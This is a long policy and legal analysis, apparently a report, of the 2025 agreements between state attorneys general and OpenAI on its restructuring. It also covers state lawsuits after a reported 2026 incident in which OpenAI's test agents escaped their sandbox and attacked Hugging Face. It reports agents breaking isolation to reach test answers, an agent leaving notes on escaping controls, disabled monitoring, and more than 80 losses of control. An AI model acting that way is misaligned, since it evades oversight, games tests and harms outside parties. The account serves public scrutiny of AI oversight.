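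The PBC isn't a party to the memorandum, which defines its parties as the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit Foundation. The commitment that the PBC will publish a report is therefore the Foundation's promise about a company it controls. If the PBC didn't publish the report, California's clearest claim would be against the Foundation, and the state could ask a judge to make the Foundation use its powers over the PBC. This probably makes little difference while the Foundation can replace the PBC's directors. It would matter much more if the Foundation gave up its special shares, which the memorandum allows.

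Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI hadn't left out any material facts, and he expressly relied on the accuracy of what it told him during the review. If it turned out that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that he was free to object again. By then, however, investors would have held ordinary shares for months or years, and a judge would hesitate to undo the whole recapitalization, especially after a stock market listing.

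Paragraph 23 may be more valuable to the state than any of these remedies. It provides that the memorandum doesn't determine either side's rights in other transactions or litigation, and the attorney general separately "reserves all rights and waives none." OpenAI therefore can't defend itself against a consumer-protection case by pointing out that it has kept its promises as a charity. The California Attorney General sued over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and asked for civil penalties, which the memorandum doesn't provide.

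### A worked example: the committee clears a disputed model

Suppose OpenAI builds a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that controls power grids. In the company's own tests, it scores just below the level at which OpenAI would require stronger safeguards. Five outside security researchers who try the model before release disagree and warn OpenAI that criminals could use it to cause blackouts. The Safety and Security Committee reads their report, questions OpenAI's staff, and clears the model. OpenAI releases it on March 1.

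On that day the attorneys general might not know about the dispute. OpenAI has to notify them of a change of control or mission, but it doesn't have to notify them of a release, send them the researchers' report, or tell them that the committee met. If the last quarterly meeting was in mid-February, the next would be in mid-May, and the model might not be on the agenda. The annual report could also be months away.

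The states would more likely learn of the danger from the researchers, if confidentiality agreements didn't prevent them from speaking. If the researchers published an open letter on March 10, California's attorney general could call for an extra meeting that week, and OpenAI would probably agree. Getting the committee's minutes and the test results might take much longer. The state could subpoena them, but companies don't always answer subpoenas quickly. In the Hugging Face case, the state complained that OpenAI had responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

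Suppose the minutes arrive in July. The state could make three main claims under charity law and the agreements:

- **OpenAI broke the memorandum.** This claim would fail on these facts. OpenAI promised a committee with the power to halt a release, and the committee had that power and chose not to use it.
- **The Foundation's directors breached their duty to the mission.** This would be difficult. The committee read the warning and asked questions about it, and a court would normally defer to directors who had informed themselves and acted in good faith.
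- **The directors considered something other than the mission.** This claim depends on evidence about their reasons. If the minutes contain only a discussion of risks and benefits, the state has none.

The attorney general could be convinced that the model was dangerous and still have no good case under the agreements. The state would then have to use other laws, which paragraph 23 allows.

The state would have a much stronger case if the minutes also recorded a committee member warning that a delay would lower the price of OpenAI's shares in a planned listing, and two others agreeing. Paragraph 8 forbids the members to consider stockholders' pecuniary interests, so the state would not have to prove that anyone could cause a blackout.

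The obvious remedy for the state to seek in court is a new review by directors who had not taken part in the earlier decision. The state could also ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would take the model off the market in the meantime. The judge would have to consider how likely the state was to win and how much harm each side would suffer, which would bring the experts' dispute before the court after all. But the final decision about the model would most likely go back to the committee, which might clear it again for better reasons.

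By this time the public would have been using the model for at least four months. OpenAI could withdraw it from its own servers, but if the company had published the model's weights, the numerical files that let anyone run it, no court could get the copies back. The FDA, by contrast, sees the evidence on a drug before the drug goes on sale.

Whitmer pointed out that shareholders who together own at least 2% of the PBC might also sue. He thought they would have a better chance than usual of winning a case that the directors had put profit before safety, because the safety rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation. For listed companies, Delaware law lowers the threshold to shares worth $2 million if that is less than 2%, so a stock market listing would greatly increase the number of possible plaintiffs. They would face the same problem as the state, though, because they would also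 need evidence of what the directors had considered.

### How observers judged the deal

Reactions to the deal in autumn 2025 depended considerably on what people compared it with. Not for Private Gain compared it mainly with OpenAI's December 2024 plan and called it "a substantial improvement", though it still considered the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission. Under the December 2024 plan, the charity would have had no control over the business, so charity law would have given the state almost no say in how OpenAI developed AI.

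The result looks worse than the 2019 to 2025 structure. The nonprofit used to control the whole business and could give it orders on any subject. Now it has direct authority only over safety and security, though it also has power over the PBC's board. The attorneys general also lost reach, because they can supervise only what the charity controls. Not for Private Gain nevertheless said there might be more oversight in practice, because the states now had specific promises to enforce and scheduled meetings.

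That is plausible, but the promises that are easiest to enforce have the least to do with the models. For example, a missed report is easier to prove than a director's improper motive for clearing a model.

Whitmer thought the deal was much better than the December plan but "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been." He most regretted the terms on AGI. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which the nonprofit alone would govern. The PBC can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft can commercialize it through 2032. The attorneys general didn't get those terms changed.

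*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, published in the newsletter Obsolete the day the deal closed, reached a similar verdict. It called the deal "a relative win on governance" compared with the earlier proposal, but weaker than the nonprofit's former control. It also pointed out that several of OpenAI's scandals had happened under that control, which is a fair reason not to expect too much of any corporate structure.

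Other critics were harsher, and most objected to the overlap between the two boards. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* quoted Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest." Orson Aguilar, who leads the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it supposedly oversees. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the safety committee to be more independent. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal but wanted to see who would serve on it and how close they were to OpenAI.

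Some of the strongest opinions on the agreements came from people with an interest in the outcome. Marc Toberoff, the lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, dismissed them as a "hastily arranged deal," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Delaware's review had in fact lasted more than a year. Senator Chris Coons, who represents Delaware, praised the deal in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) for keeping a nonprofit in control and for strengthening the state's position in corporate governance.

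The complaint that the boards overlap is the most serious, because the agreements depend on the Foundation directors' willingness to overrule the PBC. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the directors' legal duty to the mission partly made up for the overlap, since the attorneys general can enforce that duty, according to Obsolete. In September 2026 OpenAI also appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the promised second Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published on the deal's first anniversary, found that this met the minimum requirement "but not the intent," because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

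The directors may also have a reason to hurry even when they think only of the Foundation. Its warrant for more shares pays off only if the PBC's share price rises steeply. Not for Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly. Paragraph 8 bars the committee from considering stockholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder, so in principle the committee should ignore the warrant. But the Foundation would spend the money on charity, and a director might think of that as part of the mission.

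Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, compared the corporate structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) and concluded that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interests. Kolter's testimony about the two delays his committee requested is some evidence that this does not hold for every decision at OpenAI.

Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons at the time of each important decision, so that they could check whether it had considered only the mission. The memorandum contains no such requirement. If it did, and if the state could see the records promptly, the attorney general in the power-grid example could have read the committee's reasons in March instead of July.

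## The first test: which laws the states used after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about nine months after the October 2025 agreements, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents (software that uses AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction) while testing the hacking skills of its experimental models. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after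 Hugging Face had detected the attack.

When California Attorney General Bonta announced his agreement with OpenAI, he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized." The attack gave him and Jennings an obvious occasion to enforce those concessions, but they could also use laws that apply to any company, whether or not a charity controls it. California chose the general laws, as did the states that had no authority over OpenAI as a charity.

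### The investigations OpenAI already faced

Attorneys general were pursuing OpenAI under consumer law before the attack. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company under the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices over harms he attributed to ChatGPT. The suit also claimed a public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with rights the public shares, such as blocking a highway or polluting a river. Uthmeier also sought to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

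On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states. According to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026), the states wanted documents about advertising, user engagement, health data, the company's dealings with minors and older people, its models, and its internal policies. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of attorneys general in the coalition at 42. Most of the country's attorneys general were therefore already investigating OpenAI's treatment of its users, which they could do without any power over charities.

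Advocates wanted Bonta to use the power that most of the others lacked. In May a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked him to examine whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments and whether its structure protected it from conflicts of interest. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California belongs to the coalition, said he needed to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI," according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition was mainly concerned about the Foundation's assets and independence before OpenAI's planned stock market listing.

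### Fifteen states respond first

On August 3 the attorneys general of Iowa, Alabama, Texas, Florida and 11 other states wrote to Altman about the attack. All 15 were Republicans, according to the headline of Mack (2026), *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Neither Bonta nor Jennings, both Democrats, signed the letter.

In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, they told Altman that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, "including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes." They did not mention charity law or the October 2025 agreements. They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack and any earlier intrusions, and to make sure that nobody punished employees for reporting wrongdoing.

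The 15 attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it showed that it could do so "in a controlled and responsible way." This demand concerned the research itself, and California's memorandum gives Bonta no express power to make demands of that kind. The 15 couldn't enforce it without going to court either. But any of them could sue under their own state's consumer law, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a lawsuit because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

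Later that month OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The letter may have contributed, but OpenAI had other reasons to slow down, since its agents had been hacking another company for days without its staff noticing.

Alabama went further on August 24, when Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Marshall called the attack an "AI lab leak."

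The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), contains 16 requests. Marshall's office asked for the name of every employee involved in the attack or the testing that led to it, and of everyone who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. It also asked for all documents about other cases in which OpenAI's agents had entered computer systems without permission. The office defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation, but treated it as one more affiliate that might hold documents.

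These requests are much more specific than the "timely information about its operations" that OpenAI promised California. An ordinary consumer protection statute was enough for Marshall to demand the records, even though he had never negotiated with OpenAI over its structure and had no scheduled meetings with its executives.

### California and Delaware investigate

Bonta's investigation became public in early September. Drecksler (2026), summarizing a Politico report, quotes him saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start." Bonta added that he was watching whether the wider AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He did not list charity law, which makes sense for the industry as a whole, since most AI developers are not charities.

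Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Federal investigators were turning to OpenAI at about the same time. Bonta didn't need the memorandum to issue the subpoena, because California law already lets the attorney general demand documents on any matter within the office's jurisdiction.

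By then the memorandum had given Bonta's office direct access to OpenAI's executives for almost a year. He could have called an extra meeting, and perhaps he did. A subpoena has the advantage that a judge can order a company to comply without first deciding what "timely information" means.

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had served its own investigative subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring. Jennings had more reason than any other attorney general to use charity law, since Delaware law governs the Foundation's directors and she had set her own conditions for the deal. But Delaware also has consumer protection laws, and the subpoena is consistent with either approach, so it doesn't show that she invoked her conditions. If she eventually accused the Foundation's directors of neglecting their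 mission, a court would have to consider for the first time what that mission requires them to do about an unsafe test.

### What California alleges in its lawsuit

On November 16 California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court, the same court that would hear a dispute over the memorandum. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its public nuisance law. Florida had used much the same combination of laws in June.

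The state mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. OpenAI removes some safeguards from its models when it experiments with them, which makes the security of the test environment more important. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies.

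Bonta was careful to reject the idea that the AI had simply gone rogue. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had said that "the AI weaponized itself" when she announced the August letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). That description could weaken a lawsuit, because a company is easier to blame for an accident it should have expected. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

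The state alleges that, besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases containing health information, and compromised OpenAI's internal systems. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

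The difference between those figures is striking but hard to interpret. Losing control of an agent could mean anything from the agent harmlessly visiting a public website to it attacking a hospital, and OpenAI might have left out mainly trivial cases. The state responds that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If that's true, Bonta's office knew the number of incidents but couldn't judge how serious most of them were.

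### Why California used consumer and nuisance law

The two laws cover different parts of what went wrong. The state can use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge OpenAI's public assurances. In a deception case under this law, it generally doesn't have to prove that a particular customer relied on a false statement or lost money. It can compare what OpenAI said about its tests with what happened in them, which is much simpler than showing that a charity's directors acted disloyally.

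A deception claim depends on what a developer has said, so a company that says little about its safety testing would be harder to sue than one that promises a lot, even if its tests were worse. California can still argue that reckless testing is an unfair practice whatever the company has said about it, but "unfair" is a vaguer standard, and OpenAI would have more room to contest it.

Public nuisance law doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises or its relationship with customers, which matters because the victims of an escaped agent may never have used an OpenAI product. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an attack on one company's servers doesn't interfere with a right shared by the public. The state tries to preempt that argument by pointing out that a future loss of control could affect almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. The complaint mentions power grids, hospital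 systems and financial institutions, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

California courts have applied nuisance law to businesses in fairly ambitious ways. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, and made them responsible for part of the cleanup. The OpenAI case differs because much of the danger lies in tests the company hasn't run yet, while the lead paint was already on the walls of identifiable houses.

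The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI remove the nuisance and stop the practices the state calls unlawful. It also wants restitution, the profits OpenAI made from any violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted each of a million misled customers as a violation by both defendants, the maximum would be $5 billion.

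The orders could affect safety more than the penalties. A judge who found a nuisance could order OpenAI to isolate its tests more securely, monitor them continuously or let outside experts inspect them. The October 2025 memorandum sets no such technical rules. If California won such an order, OpenAI would face a legally binding standard for testing its models, based on consumer and nuisance law.

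### The charity as an ordinary defendant

The state names the Foundation, a charity, first in its lawsuit, but it groups the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI" and accuses them of the same conduct. The opening paragraphs, which summarize the case, don't mention the memorandum. In them, the state argues that AI companies have a responsibility to develop their models safely "like any business." Barmann reports that Bonta made the same point at his press conference, saying that the law forbids building or testing dangerous things without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy."

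The lawyers on the complaint also appear to come from the consumer side of Bonta's office. Nicklas Akers, the most senior of them after Bonta, has headed its Consumer Protection Section, and Stacey Schesser has supervised its privacy lawyers. A separate section handles charitable trusts.

Suing the Foundation makes practical sense because it appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. If a judge ordered only the PBC to change its testing, the order would not directly bind the Foundation, its controlling shareholder. But any penalties the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta has a duty to protect. He would have to argue that deterring unsafe tests is worth more to the public than whatever the Foundation would have done with the money.

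Some of the allegations would fit a charity case well. Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety," according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Paragraph 8 of the memorandum forbids the directors from doing roughly that, because they may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. If the directors knew that staff were ignoring the company's own policies, the state could also accuse them of breaching their duties without proving what a safe test looks like.

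There are good reasons to leave such claims out, at least at first. Paragraph 8 governs directors' decisions, and a hasty culture among researchers doesn't prove that any director made a decision for the wrong reasons. The state would need minutes and emails to prove that, and it complains that OpenAI has provided little of substance in response to its subpoenas. The memorandum also has no fixed penalties, and the PBC isn't a party to it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta could seek penalties from both organizations without evidence of what anyone said in a board meeting.

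He may also have wanted to avoid criticism of his own decision. If he claimed that OpenAI broke the memorandum, people would ask whether he should have accepted it, particularly the advocates who had asked him in May to reopen it. A consumer protection case lets him be tough on OpenAI without having to defend the memorandum.

### OpenAI's reply

According to Barmann, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that Bonta seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. He called the problem misalignment, meaning that AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He said OpenAI took it seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

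If no company knows how to keep advanced agents reliably under control, a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's conduct unreasonable just because its agents escaped. But other developers' failures are a weak answer to the deception claim. A car maker can't defend a false statement about its brakes by pointing out that other makers' brakes fail too. A widespread problem is also a reason to test more carefully, especially for a company that has deliberately removed some of its models' safeguards.

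Pusateri's account of constructive engagement is hard to reconcile with the state's claim that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation, but both could be partly right. OpenAI did tell Bonta's office about the 80 or so incidents, and it could have shared that figure while resisting demands for the records behind it. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had acknowledged in an August 26 report that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and it promised more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and more monitoring. These measures are sensible but voluntary, and Bonta wants a court to impose binding ones.

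### What the charity agreements contributed

By the time of the attack, senior staff of the PBC should have met California's lawyers two or three times under the memorandum's quarterly schedule. Those meetings might have revealed the signs that preceded the attack, though they could not have warned the state of the attack itself, which OpenAI had failed to notice. The 15 attorneys general cited press reports that staff had found notes in which an agent left instructions for escaping the company's controls, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

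OpenAI had no duty under the memorandum to report such incidents, and quite possibly nobody raised them. The state describes OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents as a recent admission, which suggests that Bonta's lawyers had not learned it from their regular meetings. The meetings may still have helped once the attack became public, because an office that already knew which executives to call could be "engaged" from the start in a way that Alabama's could not.

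The Safety and Security Committee's role is less clear. Its clearest power is over releases, but the attack came from a test. Zico Kolter testified that his committee had delayed models, but a committee that does this can still miss a dangerous experiment. Its oversight also covers development, so its members could have asked how OpenAI isolated its agents and who was watching them. The failure was mostly the company's if they asked and received false assurances, but they share responsibility for it if they never asked.

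OpenAI decided to slow its research in August, but it isn't clear whether the committee required this. Executives can slow research without an order, and they had every reason to after such an embarrassing accident. An order from the committee would be strong evidence that the 2025 deal worked, while a decision by the executives would show only that OpenAI responded to bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits, as companies without a charity in charge also do.

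*OpenAI Report Card* says that the committee "technically exists on paper." Advocates published the report in October 2026, after complaining to Bonta in May about the board's lack of independence, so it is not a neutral assessment. It also says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the attack, the fourth safety team it had closed in about two years. The closures are worrying, and they show how much the agreements leave to management, since the memorandum protects the committee but not the safety teams whose work it relies on. However, they don't show what the committee knew or did.

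The advocates' evidence about the board is stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two banking and finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. That was allowed, but it did nothing to separate the two boards. *OpenAI Report Card* also alleges a pattern of self-dealing, and its main example is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, about two months after the memorandum. The advocates say Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras.

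D'Angelo was on the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI listed its members in November 2025. A shareholder in a chip supplier has some financial interest in faster AI development, which uses more chips. There is no evidence that this affected his work on the committee, and a director can properly handle a conflict by disclosing it and staying out of the decision. But such conflicts are among the most familiar problems for charity regulators. As a charity regulator, Bonta would have a stronger case for investigating them than for asking a judge to apply "benefits all of humanity" to a cybersecurity test.

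### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board

The clearest result of the agreements in their first year was OpenAI's appointment of Paul Christiano as the promised second director from outside the PBC's board. He was appointed on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano once led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the same problem, and worked on AI safety for the US government.

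The advocates behind the report card suspect that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move, because it came during the uproar over Hugging Face. Public relations may well explain the timing, or even why he was chosen over someone less known for warning about AI. But it matters more that he has no duty to the PBC's investors and knows enough about AI models to question what its researchers tell him.

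Christiano's appointment also means that a sitting director could replace Kolter as chair of the Safety and Security Committee if he resigned. The chair must be a Foundation director who isn't on the PBC's board, and until September Kolter was the only one.

His influence will be limited if the other directors disagree with him, and most of them still sit on both boards. OpenAI had a deadline for appointing someone independent of the PBC because of the attorneys general, though it could have appointed him without any agreement.

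### Was charity law unnecessary, or did it prepare the ground?

The case that charity law was unnecessary is fairly strong. Alabama issued its subpoena before California did, and Florida, which had no authority over the Foundation as a charity, had already sued OpenAI for deceptive practices and public nuisance. If OpenAI had always been an ordinary company, California could have brought almost the same lawsuit against it. The agreements did not prevent the attack, and the state doesn't seem to have learned about the earlier losses of control through them.

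Charity law arguably still helped Bonta prepare to sue. His lawyers had spent a year and a half studying OpenAI before the October 2025 deal, and the memorandum then gave them regular access to the company's executives. They knew how the Foundation controlled the PBC, which must have made it easier to decide whom to sue. Bonta had also kept his right to sue under other laws.

California produced a more detailed public case than the other states that responded to the attack, including OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents. But California is OpenAI's home state, it has one of the largest attorney general's offices in the country, and Bonta could subpoena documents. Any of these might explain the difference, rather than the relationship that began with the charity review. A better test would compare what OpenAI gave California's lawyers with what it gave Alabama's in answer to similar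 questions. If Alabama received just as much, the relationship probably did little to help California's investigation.

The agreements' most important effect so far is arguably the change to OpenAI's board, which no other state had the power to require. They were less useful for punishing an accident or forcing the company to explain it than laws that all 50 states have in some form. The agreements could become more useful if Bonta's consumer protection lawsuit turns up records of what the Foundation's directors knew about the tests. He could then use that evidence, which he had failed to get through his powers over charities, to add a claim that the directors had put growth ahead of the mission.

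## Whether charity oversight filled a gap left by federal law

States mostly use consumer and nuisance law after something has gone wrong, as California did over the attack on Hugging Face. The people who asked the attorneys general to intervene in 2025 were worried about what OpenAI might do next, and they argued in part that hardly any law besides charity law could restrain the company.

### The argument

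Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and there were reasons to doubt that conventional regulation would work well if it came. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) pointed out that AI companies know far more about the technology than officials do and can do their research abroad. Governments that want military AI may also have little interest in restraining it.

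Charity law, by contrast, already bound a leading developer, and two attorneys general could enforce it without waiting for Congress. Page Hedley, who co-wrote the Not for Private Gain letter, made this case in May 2025 on a podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025), *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*. "We have no regulation in this space," Hedley said, so companies were deciding for themselves whether to publish their testing plans or show a model to the government before release. Hedley wanted a board with a legal duty to make investors wait two more months if a safety test needed the time, and charity law already gave OpenAI such a board.

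The nonprofits and labor leaders who petitioned Bonta similarly argued, in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that defending OpenAI's charitable assets would also advance "the public's safety" and California's policy on AI threats.

Congress could pass an AI law in any later year, but OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended most of the attorneys general's authority over the business. Even people who preferred a federal regulator therefore had a good reason to preserve that authority until one existed.

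McDonnell and Rozenshtein did not think corporate structure could replace regulation. They suggested combining the two, for example by regulating well-governed developers more lightly or by putting one or two government appointees on their boards. They also warned that unusual structures could lull regulators into "a false sense of security."

### What the law required at each stage

The gap changed a good deal between the start of Delaware's review and the end of 2026.

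| Date | Federal rules on frontier safety | State rules on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Delaware opens its review | An executive order makes developers report test results | None; California's governor has just vetoed a bill |
| October 2025: the agreements | None specific to frontier models | California has enacted SB 53, but it is not yet in force |
| December 2026 | No act of Congress; export controls and voluntary commitments | SB 53 is in force; New York's RAISE Act starts on January 1, 2027 |

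The federal rule of October 2024 came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed a year earlier. The order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The department could not use the order to stop a release, but OpenAI did have to report to a federal agency about safety when Jennings began her review.

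California's legislature passed a much stricter rule, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, ten days before Jennings opened her review. News of OpenAI's restructuring plan prompted the review, so the two events were probably unrelated. But the veto left charity law as one of the few ways a state could influence a frontier developer before a release.

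President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Hedley's complaint in May that there was no regulation was therefore more accurate than it would have been when the review began.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had written safety policies that met many of the requirements of SB 53, according to *Introducing SB53 info*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong while the bill was pending. But no law required them to follow those policies.

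Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, on September 29, 2025, 28 days before the date of Attorney General Bonta's memorandum with OpenAI. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. Bonta therefore knew when he settled with OpenAI under charity law that he would soon be enforcing an AI safety statute against the same company. If the gap was the absence of any state AI safety law in force, the charity-law agreements with OpenAI filled it for about two months.

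### The memorandum, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Whether the agreements were still worth having depends on how much they overlap with the statutes. SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

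New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states require the same framework and transparency report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties. The table's only penalty figures for New York come from AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does*.

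| | California's memorandum | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The OpenAI Foundation | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Large frontier developers |
| Main duties | Keep a safety committee, consider only the mission in safety decisions, meet the state | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | The same framework and report |
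| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces | California's attorney general | California's attorney general | The Department of Financial Services and, for some duties, the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | No fixed penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 is better than the memorandum at getting information to the state and the public, and it also covers OpenAI's largest competitors. The framework it requires must address risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The memorandum spells out a power for the Safety and Security Committee to halt releases, but not internal use.

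The duty to report covers only some incidents. The legislature limited some kinds of "critical safety incident" to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. In the final law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organizations of misaligned activity by its models, Duball reports. The models had bypassed security controls, disrupted online services or otherwise harmed websites. Most of these cases would probably fall outside the loss-of-control category because nobody was physically hurt. Some might still count under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

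SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. This could give Bonta information that OpenAI's executives would not volunteer at a quarterly meeting. But the protection may not cover disclosures to outside researchers. Duball reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees in 2026 over allegations that they had shared confidential information with independent evaluators. The company said they had violated its procedures for sensitive information.

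The memorandum is stronger than SB 53 on who makes decisions. SB 53 does not require a board committee that can halt a release, and it does not forbid directors to consider profit. It also does not let Bonta reject a company's framework because he thinks it is too weak. The legislature removed a proposed provision letting him update the law's key definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It instead assigned the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature.

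Charity law and SB 53 could also work together. SB 53 makes OpenAI's own framework legally binding, which supplies a standard that the company's charitable purpose lacks. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly let a corporation break the law act in bad faith, and the business judgment rule doesn't protect them. If the Foundation's directors knew that the company was ignoring its framework, Bonta or Jennings could bring a much simpler charity case than one about the meaning of "benefits all of humanity."

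### The September 2026 accusation against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of this kind of failure in September 2026. It claimed that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May, OpenAI had published the framework required by the law, promising to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model would get a risk tier from one to three in every category, and higher tiers would require particular safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

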